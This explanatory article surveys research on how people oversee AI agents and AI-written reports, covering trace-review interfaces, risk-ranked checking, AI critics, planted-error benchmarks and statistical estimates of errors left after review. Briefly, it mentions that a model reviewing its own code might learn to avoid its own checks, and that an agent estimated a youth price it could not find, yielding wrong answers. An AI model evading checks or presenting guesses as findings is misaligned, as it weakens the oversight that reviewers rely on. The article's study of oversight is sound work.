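An AI agent that uses a web browser typically leaves a long trace of steps, explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, tested how well people find errors in such traces. They ran three studies of an agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

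In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the trace wordy and repetitive.

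The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met or not, and stated the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, but they spent almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary was tested on a different set of three questions, so the questions may explain some or all of the difference.

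People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website and looked up prices in a sensible order even if the agent read the wrong price, so a reviewer can see more steps in such a summary without checking any more of them.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

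| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time to accept a correct answer | 208 seconds | 211 seconds | 0.03 | −0.56 to 0.63 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

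Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to the spread of the individual results, which allows comparison of measures in different units. For the last three rows of the table, it is

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right) \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{standard}}}{s}$$

where the two *x̄* are the averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of judgements. The first factor corrects for small samples. For the time to reject a wrong answer, (230 − 271)/61.7 is about −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

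The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a detection rate of 54%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the standard trace.

The effect on time is therefore estimated from 13 judgements per interface, and the effect on confidence from 11. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, and the one for confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the judgements were independent, although each participant made several. The people who missed errors, or the questions they missed them on, may also have differed between the new interface and the standard trace.

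Even if the time saving is real, it would hardly help the reviewer of the invented report. Participants rejected wrong answers about 15% faster but accepted correct ones no faster, and 285 of the report's 300 claims are correct.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. The researchers plausibly suggest that the green ticks beside met requirements may have made participants more confident. They wrote the specifications by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Because each tick is another claim by the agent, reviewers who count ticked requirements as checked will overstate how much they have checked.

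Everyday detection rates may be lower than 54%. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task to check the answer, but several said they would not make that effort for ordinary, low-stakes work.

### Ranking claims by risk

*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyses a mathematical model called attention-constrained inference. A quick screen scores each of *K* items, and the *B* highest-scoring items then get careful checks. In a review, the items are claims and the aim is to find the wrong ones. The screen could be a list of the AI's past mistakes, a search for figures without citations, or another AI model.

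Suppose an output has 300 claims and 15 errors, and a reviewer can carefully check 65 claims. A random selection would include about three of the errors on average, or 22%. If a ranking instead puts nine of the errors, or 60%, among the top 65 claims, the hit rate (the share of checks that land on an error) rises from 5% to 14%.

You proves an upper limit on the hit rate *h*:

$$h \le p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}}\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}$$

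Here *p* is the share of all claims that are wrong, and *J* is the information, in bits, that the screen's score gives about whether a claim is wrong. If the screen only sorts claims into the top 65 and the rest, *J* is about 0.026 bits in this example. Identifying every error with certainty would take about 0.29 bits per claim, so the screen nearly triples the hit rate with less than a tenth of that information. The formula gives only an upper limit on the hit rate, which here is 25%, well above the actual 14%.

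Screening more items also helps, but sometimes only slightly. A paper by You shows that when careful checks reach only a tiny fraction of the items, the benefit depends on whether some items score far above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only logarithmically with the size of the pool. An organisation that screens thousands of reports to choose ten for careful review can therefore expect little from screening thousands more, unless the worst reports stand out clearly.

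In You's model, a careful check always shows whether an item was worth checking, but human reviewers make mistakes. At the detection rates assumed earlier (72% for comparing a claim with its source and 20% for only reading it), the expected catch rates are:

- random choice: 0.22 × 0.72 + 0.78 × 0.20 = 31%, or 4.7 errors
- useful ranking: 0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 51%, or 7.7 errors.

The second figure may be too high, because a screen tends to pick out errors that are easy to notice. If the reviewer would have spotted many of the nine just by reading, comparing them with their sources gains less. Ranking also has to be quick, because if it took the reviewer 20 minutes, there would be time for ten fewer checks.

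Likelihood of error is only part of risk, since some errors do far more harm than others and some claims take much longer to check. A better order ranks claims by the harm that a check is expected to prevent per minute:

$$\frac{\text{chance the claim is wrong} \times \text{harm if it is} \times \text{gain in detection}}{\text{minutes to check}}$$

Suppose a claim about a pending lawsuit has a 2% chance of being wrong, would cost €50,000 if it were, and takes ten minutes to check. A claim about office rents has a 20% chance of being wrong, would cost €500 if it were, and takes two minutes to check. If checking raises the chance of catching an error from 20% to 72%, it prevents €52 of expected harm per minute for the lawsuit claim and €26 for the rent claim. The lawsuit claim should come first, even though it is less likely to be wrong and takes longer to check. If other claims depend on a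 figure, the harm from an error in that figure should include the harm from the errors it causes in those claims.

A reviewer who follows this order may find fewer errors but prevent more harm, so the catch rate alone would undervalue the review.

### Why a ranked sample misstates the error rate

Suppose 15 of 300 claims are wrong, and nine of those errors are among the 65 highest-ranked claims. The error rate in that group is 14%, and applying it to all 300 claims would overestimate the total at about 42 errors. Assuming that the other 235 claims are correct because they ranked lower would also be a mistake, since they contain six errors.

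To correct the estimate, a reviewer would need to know what share of all the errors the ranking put in the top 65, and they can't work that out from the ranked sample. Nine errors in 65 checks could come from a report with 15 errors and a useful ranking, or from a report with 42 errors and a ranking no better than chance.

A result by Russo and Zou, cited in You's paper, limits the bias that arises when data determine what to analyse. The less information the selection uses, the smaller the maximum bias. A very weak ranking would therefore barely distort the estimate, but it would also do little to find errors. To find errors and still get a reliable estimate, a reviewer can use most of the checks on high-ranked claims and keep some for randomly chosen claims, which the next section covers.

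Planted errors can test a ranking if someone inserts them before the screen runs, but the result will be too favourable if the screen detects them more easily than real errors. If 80% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones reach the top 65, the test will show a catch rate of about 62% instead of the actual 51%.

### Early AI critics

An AI critic goes further than a ranking by describing possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. With summaries that other people had written to be misleading, they found the intended flaws 50% more often. These relative gains do not show how many flaws people still missed, since going from finding 20% of flaws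 to 30%, or from 60% to 90%, is a gain of 50%.

OpenAI followed this with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate several criticisms of it. They used these ratings to train a model to write better criticisms. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code by hand. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Without help, they wrote fewer comments, and they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

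CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they seem to have been better at removing false alarms than at finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a substantial problem. In a separate check, second reviewers without criticisms gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much the criticisms helped people find problems, because the first group reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The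 criticisms may also have persuaded some contractors to agree. But the result suggests that a critic can be used to rank answers for review, and answers whose criticisms got high automatic scores were more likely to contain real problems.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems. The errors included reversed conclusions from cited papers, swapped digits, wrong signs in equations and contradictions between the abstract and the main text. Each altered copy contained at most four errors.

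The table shows the share of planted errors that three general-purpose models found when given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions on what to check.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
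| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models and checking tools, found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Human reviewers in the BMJ trial found roughly 30% of major errors, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that had a definite location and that a reviewer could objectively establish. They left out questions such as whether an experiment was adequate.

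A panel of AI models decided which errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked 132 of its decisions, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. In astrophysics, the best systems found 80–91% of numerical errors, but Skepthical found only 47% of citation errors and the other 11 systems at most 27%. Skepthical had to open the cited papers, while Claude Code, a coding agent, could have downloaded them but never did. Several systems found a much larger share of citation errors in machine learning, up to 60%, apparently because the models' training data covered more of that literature. A company's internal sales figures aren't in any model's training data, so an AI critic without access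 to them will probably check claims about them no better than these systems checked citations in astrophysics.

AI critics can also leave claims unchecked. Skepthical's citation and numerical checks missed errors mainly because the system never selected the relevant claims for checking. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the critic checked every unflagged claim.

### False alarms and OpenAI's code reviewer

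Most systems in the benchmark had low false-positive rates, many below 10%. But Zubeldia and colleagues define this rate as the share of flags that were clearly false, not the share of correct claims that were flagged. In the invented report, a critic that flags nine wrong claims and one correct one has a false-positive rate of 10% by their definition, but it has flagged only 0.4% of the correct claims.

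On the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, Skepthical raised 106 flags, or about seven per paper. Only 2.8% were clearly false, but a reviewer would still have to read the rest and decide whether they mattered. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

OpenAI chose to limit false alarms in its code reviewer even though this meant missing more bugs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

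$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a comment takes €10 of a developer's time to verify, and a false alarm costs another €20. A comment about a bug that would cost €200 is worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right, but for a €20 bug the chance has to be at least 75%. A critic that follows this rule will leave out many comments about possible minor errors, so the absence of comments is weaker evidence that there are no minor errors than that there are no serious ones.

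At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. They did so for 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These percentages are only a rough guide to accuracy, since developers can act on mistaken comments or ignore correct ones. In a 2025 talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several comments that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right. Few reviewers with a three-hour limit would spend that long on one comment.

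The response rate also does not account for bugs that the reviewer never mentioned. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known bugs the reviewer found, but people had already identified all of them, so the test could not measure how well it finds bugs that people miss. They also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures.

### Errors that both the critic and the reviewer miss

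As with two human readers, a critic and a reviewer help most when they miss different errors. If the critic finds 60% of the errors, the reviewer finds 31%, and their misses are unrelated, 28% of the errors remain. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 39% remain, barely fewer than the 40% the critic misses alone.

The benchmark has no human reviewers, but it shows how much the errors found by different AI systems overlap. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions found numerical and citation errors almost independently. At their measured rates, using both would miss about 2% of numerical errors but about 40% of citation errors, because each system misses so many citation errors on its own. For citations, a second AI critic is therefore a poor substitute for having a person open the sources.

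A critic may share blind spots with the model whose work it checks. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but say they have no direct way to measure this. They report that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code.

### Reviewers who check only what was flagged

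Trębacz reports that some people have begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as verification. If 20 of every 100 code changes contain a serious bug and the critic finds half of them with no false alarms, 90 changes get a clean review and 10 of those still contain a serious bug. A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a serious bug from 20% to about 11%, which is useful but doesn't verify the change.

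A reviewer who checks only the flagged claims may find more or fewer errors than one without a critic, depending on how many errors the critic finds. Suppose a critic flags 20 claims in the invented report, and the reviewer's detection rates stay at 72% for comparing and 20% for reading. The table shows the expected number of errors found.

| How the reviewer works | Critic flags 60% of errors | Critic flags 25% of errors |
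|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and compares 65 random claims, without the critic | 4.7 of 15 | 4.7 of 15 |
| Compares only the 20 flagged claims | 6.5 of 15 | 2.7 of 15 |
| Reads everything, compares the 20 flagged claims and 45 others | 8.2 of 15 | 5.9 of 15 |

On these assumptions, checking only the flagged claims is better than working without a critic if the critic finds more than about 43% of the errors. Most of the benchmark's systems exceeded that for numerical errors, but only Skepthical did for citation errors in astrophysics. Checking only the flagged claims also takes 40 minutes instead of three hours, so reviewers may be tempted to do it even with a poor critic.

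Detection rates measured on flagged claims don't apply to unflagged ones, because a flag tells the reviewer where to look and often what to look for. An organisation can measure the difference by planting errors, running the critic, and recording separately how many flagged and unflagged errors the reviewer finds. The planted errors would need to include plenty that the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues faced a similar problem when collecting bugs to train CriticGPT, and asked contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts.

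## Estimating the errors left after review

An organisation can estimate how many errors remain in a reviewed report from assumptions about the reviewer, from how much two reviewers agree, or by rechecking a sample. These methods give quite different estimates for the invented report.

### Combining coverage, attention and detection

The reviewer of the invented report has three hours, in which they read all 300 claims and compare 65 of them (22%) with their sources. Suppose they are attentive 90% of the time when comparing and 70% of the time when only reading, which is in the middle of the usual range for reading. When attentive, they find 90% of errors by comparing and 20% by only reading. They therefore catch 81% of the errors in the compared claims and 14% of those in the rest. If the errors are evenly spread, the catch rate is

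$$0.2167 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.7833 \times 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.1755 + 0.1097 \approx 0.285$$

On average, the review finds about four of the 15 errors and leaves about eleven. The earlier assumptions of 72% for comparing and 20% for reading meant that the review would find 31% of errors, so the result has hardly changed.

Even if these rates were exactly right, a single review could find noticeably more or fewer errors than average. If the reviewer catches or misses each error independently, they will find between two and seven of the 15 errors in about nine reviews out of ten.

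The rates themselves are also uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Catch rate | Errors left, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 10.7 |
| Comparing catches 54% of errors, the accuracy of people given Wikipedia passages in Si's experiment | 23% | 11.6 |
| Only reading catches 33%, as among physicians editing AI replies | 43% | 8.5 |
| Each comparison takes five minutes, so the reviewer compares 26 claims | 20% | 12.0 |
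| A good ranking puts nine of the 15 errors among the 65 compared claims | 54% | 6.9 |

Because the reviewer checks 78% of the claims only by reading them, raising the detection rate for reading by ten percentage points adds almost eight points to the catch rate, while the same improvement in comparing adds about two.

If the required chance of catching an error is 80%, the verified fraction is 22%, because comparing catches 81% of errors. If the required chance is 90%, the verified fraction is zero. A small drop in attention would make it zero by the 80% standard too, since a reviewer who was attentive 88% of the time when comparing, instead of 90%, would have a 79% chance of catching an error.

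The reviewer could meet the 90% standard for some claims by comparing each of them twice, which catches 96% of errors if the two comparisons fail independently. But the reviewer has time to do this for only 32 claims, or 11%, and the catch rate for the whole report falls to about 23%. This could still be the right choice if a few claims matter far more than the others.

### Working back from the number of corrections

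If the reviewer corrects six errors, dividing six by the catch rate of 28.5% gives an estimate of 21 errors in all, with 15 left. The invented report actually has nine left. If the reviewer had corrected only two, the same calculation would give seven errors in all and five left, when there were really 13. The fewer errors the reviewer catches, the lower the estimate of errors left, even though more actually remain.

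The number of corrections can't be used to estimate the remaining errors unless the catch rate is known. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, point out that one inspector's counts aren't enough to estimate both the number of defects and the catch rate, however many items the inspector examines. The organisation therefore needs either a second inspector or a separate way to measure the catch rate, such as planted errors (which gave an estimate of 15 errors in the earlier example).

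### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two reviewers who search the same document separately. If the first finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

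$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer of the invented report finds six errors, the other finds five, and three of these errors are the same. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The first reviewer found three of the second's five errors, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all errors, their six findings imply a total of ten.

Chapman's version of the formula adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which reduces bias in small samples and gives an answer even when the reviewers have no findings in common. Its estimate is (7 × 6)/4 − 1 = 9.5.

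The true total is 15. The reviewers found eight different errors between them, so an estimate of ten implies that two remain, when in fact seven remain.

The formula's estimate was too low because some errors are easier to find than others, and both reviewers find the easy ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of five easy errors and a 20% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. Each reviewer then finds 5.5 errors on average, and they have about 2.9 of these in common. Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimate of about 11 errors instead of 15, even though neither reviewer affected the other's chance of finding any particular error. If both reviewers' attention lapses on the same tedious pages, the estimate will be even lower.

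The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If an accountant checks the figures and a lawyer checks the legal claims, the accountant might find six errors and the lawyer five, with only one in common, which gives an estimate of 30 errors in total.

Chance also matters with such small numbers. If the reviewers had shared two errors instead of three, the estimate would have been 15, and with four it would have been 7.5. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates because intervals are more informative. But an interval that allows only for chance can also mislead. In this example, the usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is about 1.8, so a rough 95% interval ends at 13 and excludes the true total.

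### Tests of capture–recapture in software inspection

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested this method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using records of inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. The professionals had checked requirements documents with known defects. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible group of a given size from its inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from each group's findings, and compared the estimate with the known number.

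The median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. Even the best version for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With two inspectors, versions that allow for differences between defects or between inspectors did worse than the simplest one, which assumes every defect is equally easy to find.

With four or five inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that lets some defects be harder to find than others and uses a calculation called the jackknife. In its simplest form, this adds to the errors found a share of those that only one person found:

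$$\hat N = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1$$

*D* is the number of different errors found, *k* is the number of reviewers and *f*₁ is the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found. The two reviewers of the invented report found eight different errors, five of which were found by only one reviewer, so the estimate is 10.5. The recommended models had a median error of 5–16% with at least four inspectors. The true error may have been larger, because the known totals would leave out any defect that nobody noticed.

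*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommend the same jackknife model, but that there was little experience of using it in practice. Having four people review one business report would be expensive, so the method seems better suited to work that already has many testers, such as crowdtesting, where a company invites large numbers of people to look for bugs. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that treats each batch of bug reports as a new catch.

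An organisation can also use its past results to correct the estimate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, propose a correction that groups faults and applies a factor based on experience. If thorough audits of earlier reports had shown that two reviewers' estimates were typically two-thirds of the true number, the organisation could multiply the estimate of ten by 1.5 to get 15. The factor would need updating whenever the AI or the reviewers changed.

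Two reviewers' counts can be useful even if nobody recorded which errors they had in common. When a report contains many errors, both reviewers tend to find more, so their counts rise and fall together across reports. Gadrich and Katriel show how to estimate the average number of defects from this relationship:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\bar r_1 \times \bar r_2}{S_{12}}$$

Here *r̄*₁ and *r̄*₂ are the two reviewers' average counts and *S*₁₂ is the covariance between their counts. In simulations with ten defects per item on average, the estimates from 100 items averaged 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. But the method assumes the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If AI reports average 15 errors but have a variance of 45, because a few reports have far more errors than the rest, the formula will give an estimate of only about five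 errors per report.

### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the remaining errors is to thoroughly recheck a random sample of claims. Suppose the reviewer has corrected six errors and missed nine. An auditor then checks 60 of the 300 claims, spending as long as each one takes, and finds two errors. That rate of 3.3% implies that about ten errors remain in the whole report.

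The estimate is close, but the auditor could easily have found none or five. The Wilson interval for two errors in 60 is about 1% to 11%, or 3 to 34 errors in the report. The range is wide, but unlike the other estimates, it does not depend on assumptions about the reviewer's attention or how easy the errors are to find.

The estimate depends on how many errors the auditor catches. If the auditor misses 20% of the errors in the sample, the two they found should count as 2.5, and the estimate rises to 12 or 13 errors. The auditor's miss rate, like the reviewer's, can't be worked out from their own error count, but planting errors or using a second auditor could reveal it.

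The sample also has to be random, so comparisons chosen by a risk ranking can't be included. If the reviewer used 20 of the 65 comparisons on randomly chosen claims, the estimate would be unbiased but very imprecise. Finding two errors in those 20 would give an interval of about 3% to 30% for the error rate.

An audit of 60 claims takes two hours at two minutes per claim, or five hours if a thorough check takes five minutes. Few organisations will spend that much time on every report. They could instead check ten random claims from each of 30 reports. If nine of those 300 claims were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. This estimates how many errors typically remain after review in that organisation, but it can't show whether any one report is unusually bad. The interval would also be too narrow if errors tend to cluster in the same reports.

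Agent logs make this problem worse because one mistake can affect many later steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. An auditor who samples steps from one such log might find ten wrong steps with a single cause. Sampling whole runs and tracing each failure back to its first wrong step would give a more useful count.

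### When the sample contains no errors

If the auditor finds no errors in *n* random claims, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If a share *p* of all claims is wrong, the chance that none of the *n* sampled claims is wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 claims, the limit is 5%, or 15 errors in the invented report. That is as many as the report had before anyone reviewed it. (The rule is slightly pessimistic for a sample that includes a fifth of the report. An exact calculation gives 13.)

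Ruling out even a few errors in a short document requires checking most of it. To be 95% confident that fewer than three of the 300 claims are wrong, the auditor would have to check about 190 and find no errors. To be equally confident that none are wrong, they would have to check 285 and find no errors.

Like any check of a report's claims, an audit can't detect omissions. Williams also argues that a judgment about one generated document gives no information about others. This is a good reason not to treat one clean report as proof that the AI is reliable, but an organisation that samples claims from many reports of the same kind can estimate how often such claims are wrong.

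### Samples of discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers use a similar test when they have to hand over relevant documents from a very large collection. *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerned lawsuits over the price of a medicine. The cases probably involved millions of documents. Both sides had agreed to find the relevant ones with keyword searches, but the plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the searches didn't return. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant.

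The drug company objected that the sample would be expensive but gave no evidence, and the court found the sample reasonable. The plaintiffs had proposed a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. Under the standard formula, that means sampling at most 2,401 documents, a tiny part of a collection of millions. The same precision for the invented report would require checking 267 of its 300 claims, because the necessary sample size falls only slightly as the population shrinks, until the sample is a large share of the population.

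A low elusion rate doesn't necessarily mean the search found most of the relevant documents. If a search returns 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, an elusion rate of 1% means it missed another 10,000, half of all the relevant documents. Similarly, after six corrections, 97% of the claims in the invented report are right, but 60% of the original errors remain.

The estimate also depends on which items the auditor samples. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have classified as relevant or irrelevant. For an AI report, the sample should include claims the reviewer compared with a source and claims they corrected. An audit limited to claims the reviewer read without checking would miss wrong corrections and errors they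 overlooked when comparing claims with sources.

### What a clean review proves

Suppose that before the review there is a 50% chance that the report contains one serious error, and otherwise it contains none. The reviewer has a 28.5% chance of catching a serious error and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the error is there becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times (1 - 0.285)}{0.5 \times (1 - 0.285) + 0.5} \approx 0.42$$

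Three hours of review have lowered the chance of a serious error from 50% to 42%. The table shows how the result changes with the kind of review, assuming no false alarms.

| Review | Chance of catching the error | Chance of a serious error after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Only reading | 14% | 46% |
| The three-hour review | 28.5% | 42% |
| Two such reviews that miss errors independently | 49% | 34% |
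| Comparing every claim that could contain the error with its source | 81% | 16% |

If only 65 claims could contain a serious error, the reviewer could achieve the result in the last row in the same three hours by comparing those claims. This would protect the recipient much better than comparing 65 random claims, but only if the reviewer can tell in advance which claims could contain a serious error. Lowering the chance from 50% to 5% would require a catch rate of about 95%.

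When errors are common, a review that finds none is a reason to doubt the reviewer. If every report contained 15 errors, a reviewer with a 28.5% catch rate would miss all of them in fewer than one report in 100. If one review in ten came from someone who never looked at the report, those people would account for about 94% of the reviews that found nothing.

The right interpretation depends on how many errors the AI usually makes, so an organisation should know this before treating clean reviews as good news.

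### How much review a target requires

An organisation can also choose a target catch rate and calculate how much review it would take. If the reviewer of the invented report compares a share *x* of the claims and only reads the rest, the catch rate is 0.81*x* + 0.14(1 − *x*). Setting this equal to the target and solving for *x* gives the share of claims the reviewer needs to compare.

| Target catch rate | Claims to compare | Total time |
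|---|---|---|
| 28.5% | 65 | 3 hours |
| 50% | 162 | 6 h 14 min |
| 75% | 274 | 9 h 58 min |
| 90% | Impossible, even with all 300 | – |

These times don't account for fatigue, so the longer ones are underestimates. The last target can't be met because comparing catches only 81% of errors. Meeting it would require better checks or a second reviewer.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in *READY or Not*, a Scale AI study of AI agents that audit patient records. In one task, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or say that data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to state its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts with confidence below a threshold would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would stand without review.

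The share of cases that end up right is

$$R = c \times a + (1 - c) \times h$$

where *c* is the share accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the cases. They assumed that *h* is 90%.

They tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used half the cases to choose the threshold that sent the fewest cases to review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then tested this threshold on the other half, where a 95% lower confidence bound on *R*, given the assumed *h*, had to reach the target. With a target of 76%, two systems of almost equal accuracy needed different amounts of review.

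| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Same, if review always succeeds | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| Same, if review succeeds 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |

Stated confidence was a better guide to mistakes for Sonnet 5 than for GPT-5.4. In a random pair of one right and one wrong Sonnet 5 verdict, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Based on the published results, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

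The exact size of the gap is less reliable. Systems tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, so the threshold can move only in steps, and a small change in the target can greatly change the share of cases needing review. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 for 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. When the researchers also counted as failures the correct verdicts reached by a seriously flawed process, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were closer, needing review for 46.9% and 41.6% of cases.

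With only 10.9% of cases sent to a person, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. The system still failed the test because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target.

The results depend heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to succeed. If that rate is 80% instead of 90%, the share of GPT-5.4's cases sent to review rises from 39.2% to 68.8%. If reviewers succeed 90% of the time, sending them more cases can't raise overall reliability above 90%.

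Whether 90% is realistic depends on how the reviewer works. The figure counts every reviewed case that ends up right, including those where the AI was right and the reviewer left its verdict alone, so it is not a detection rate. Combining results from both halves of the data suggests that roughly 46% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts sent for review were already right. A reviewer who corrected a third of the wrong verdicts, about the rate at which physicians caught faulty AI replies, would raise that to only 64%, below the minimum of 67.7% that Sonnet 5 needs to pass with its threshold. A clinician who works through the patient's record independently would probably do much better but take longer on each case.

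Choosing which items to review first can reduce the number of errors left. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which describes correcting two datasets of sentences translated into logical formulas, people first review items where an AI judge gave no clear verdict, then those it rejected, and then, if there is time, those it accepted. Accuracy rises fastest in the first groups, so stopping early leaves fewer errors than it would with a random order.

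### What a review report should state

A short record of the review could give the recipient the information needed for these calculations, which a signature or the word "reviewed" does not. The table shows what that record might contain for the invented report after the review and the audit of 60 claims.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | 12,000 words, 300 checkable claims |
| Examination | 65 claims compared with their cited sources, 235 only read, none unread |
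| Choice of claims to compare | Random |
| Time | Three hours, one reviewer |
| Corrections | Six, each with the original wording and the source |
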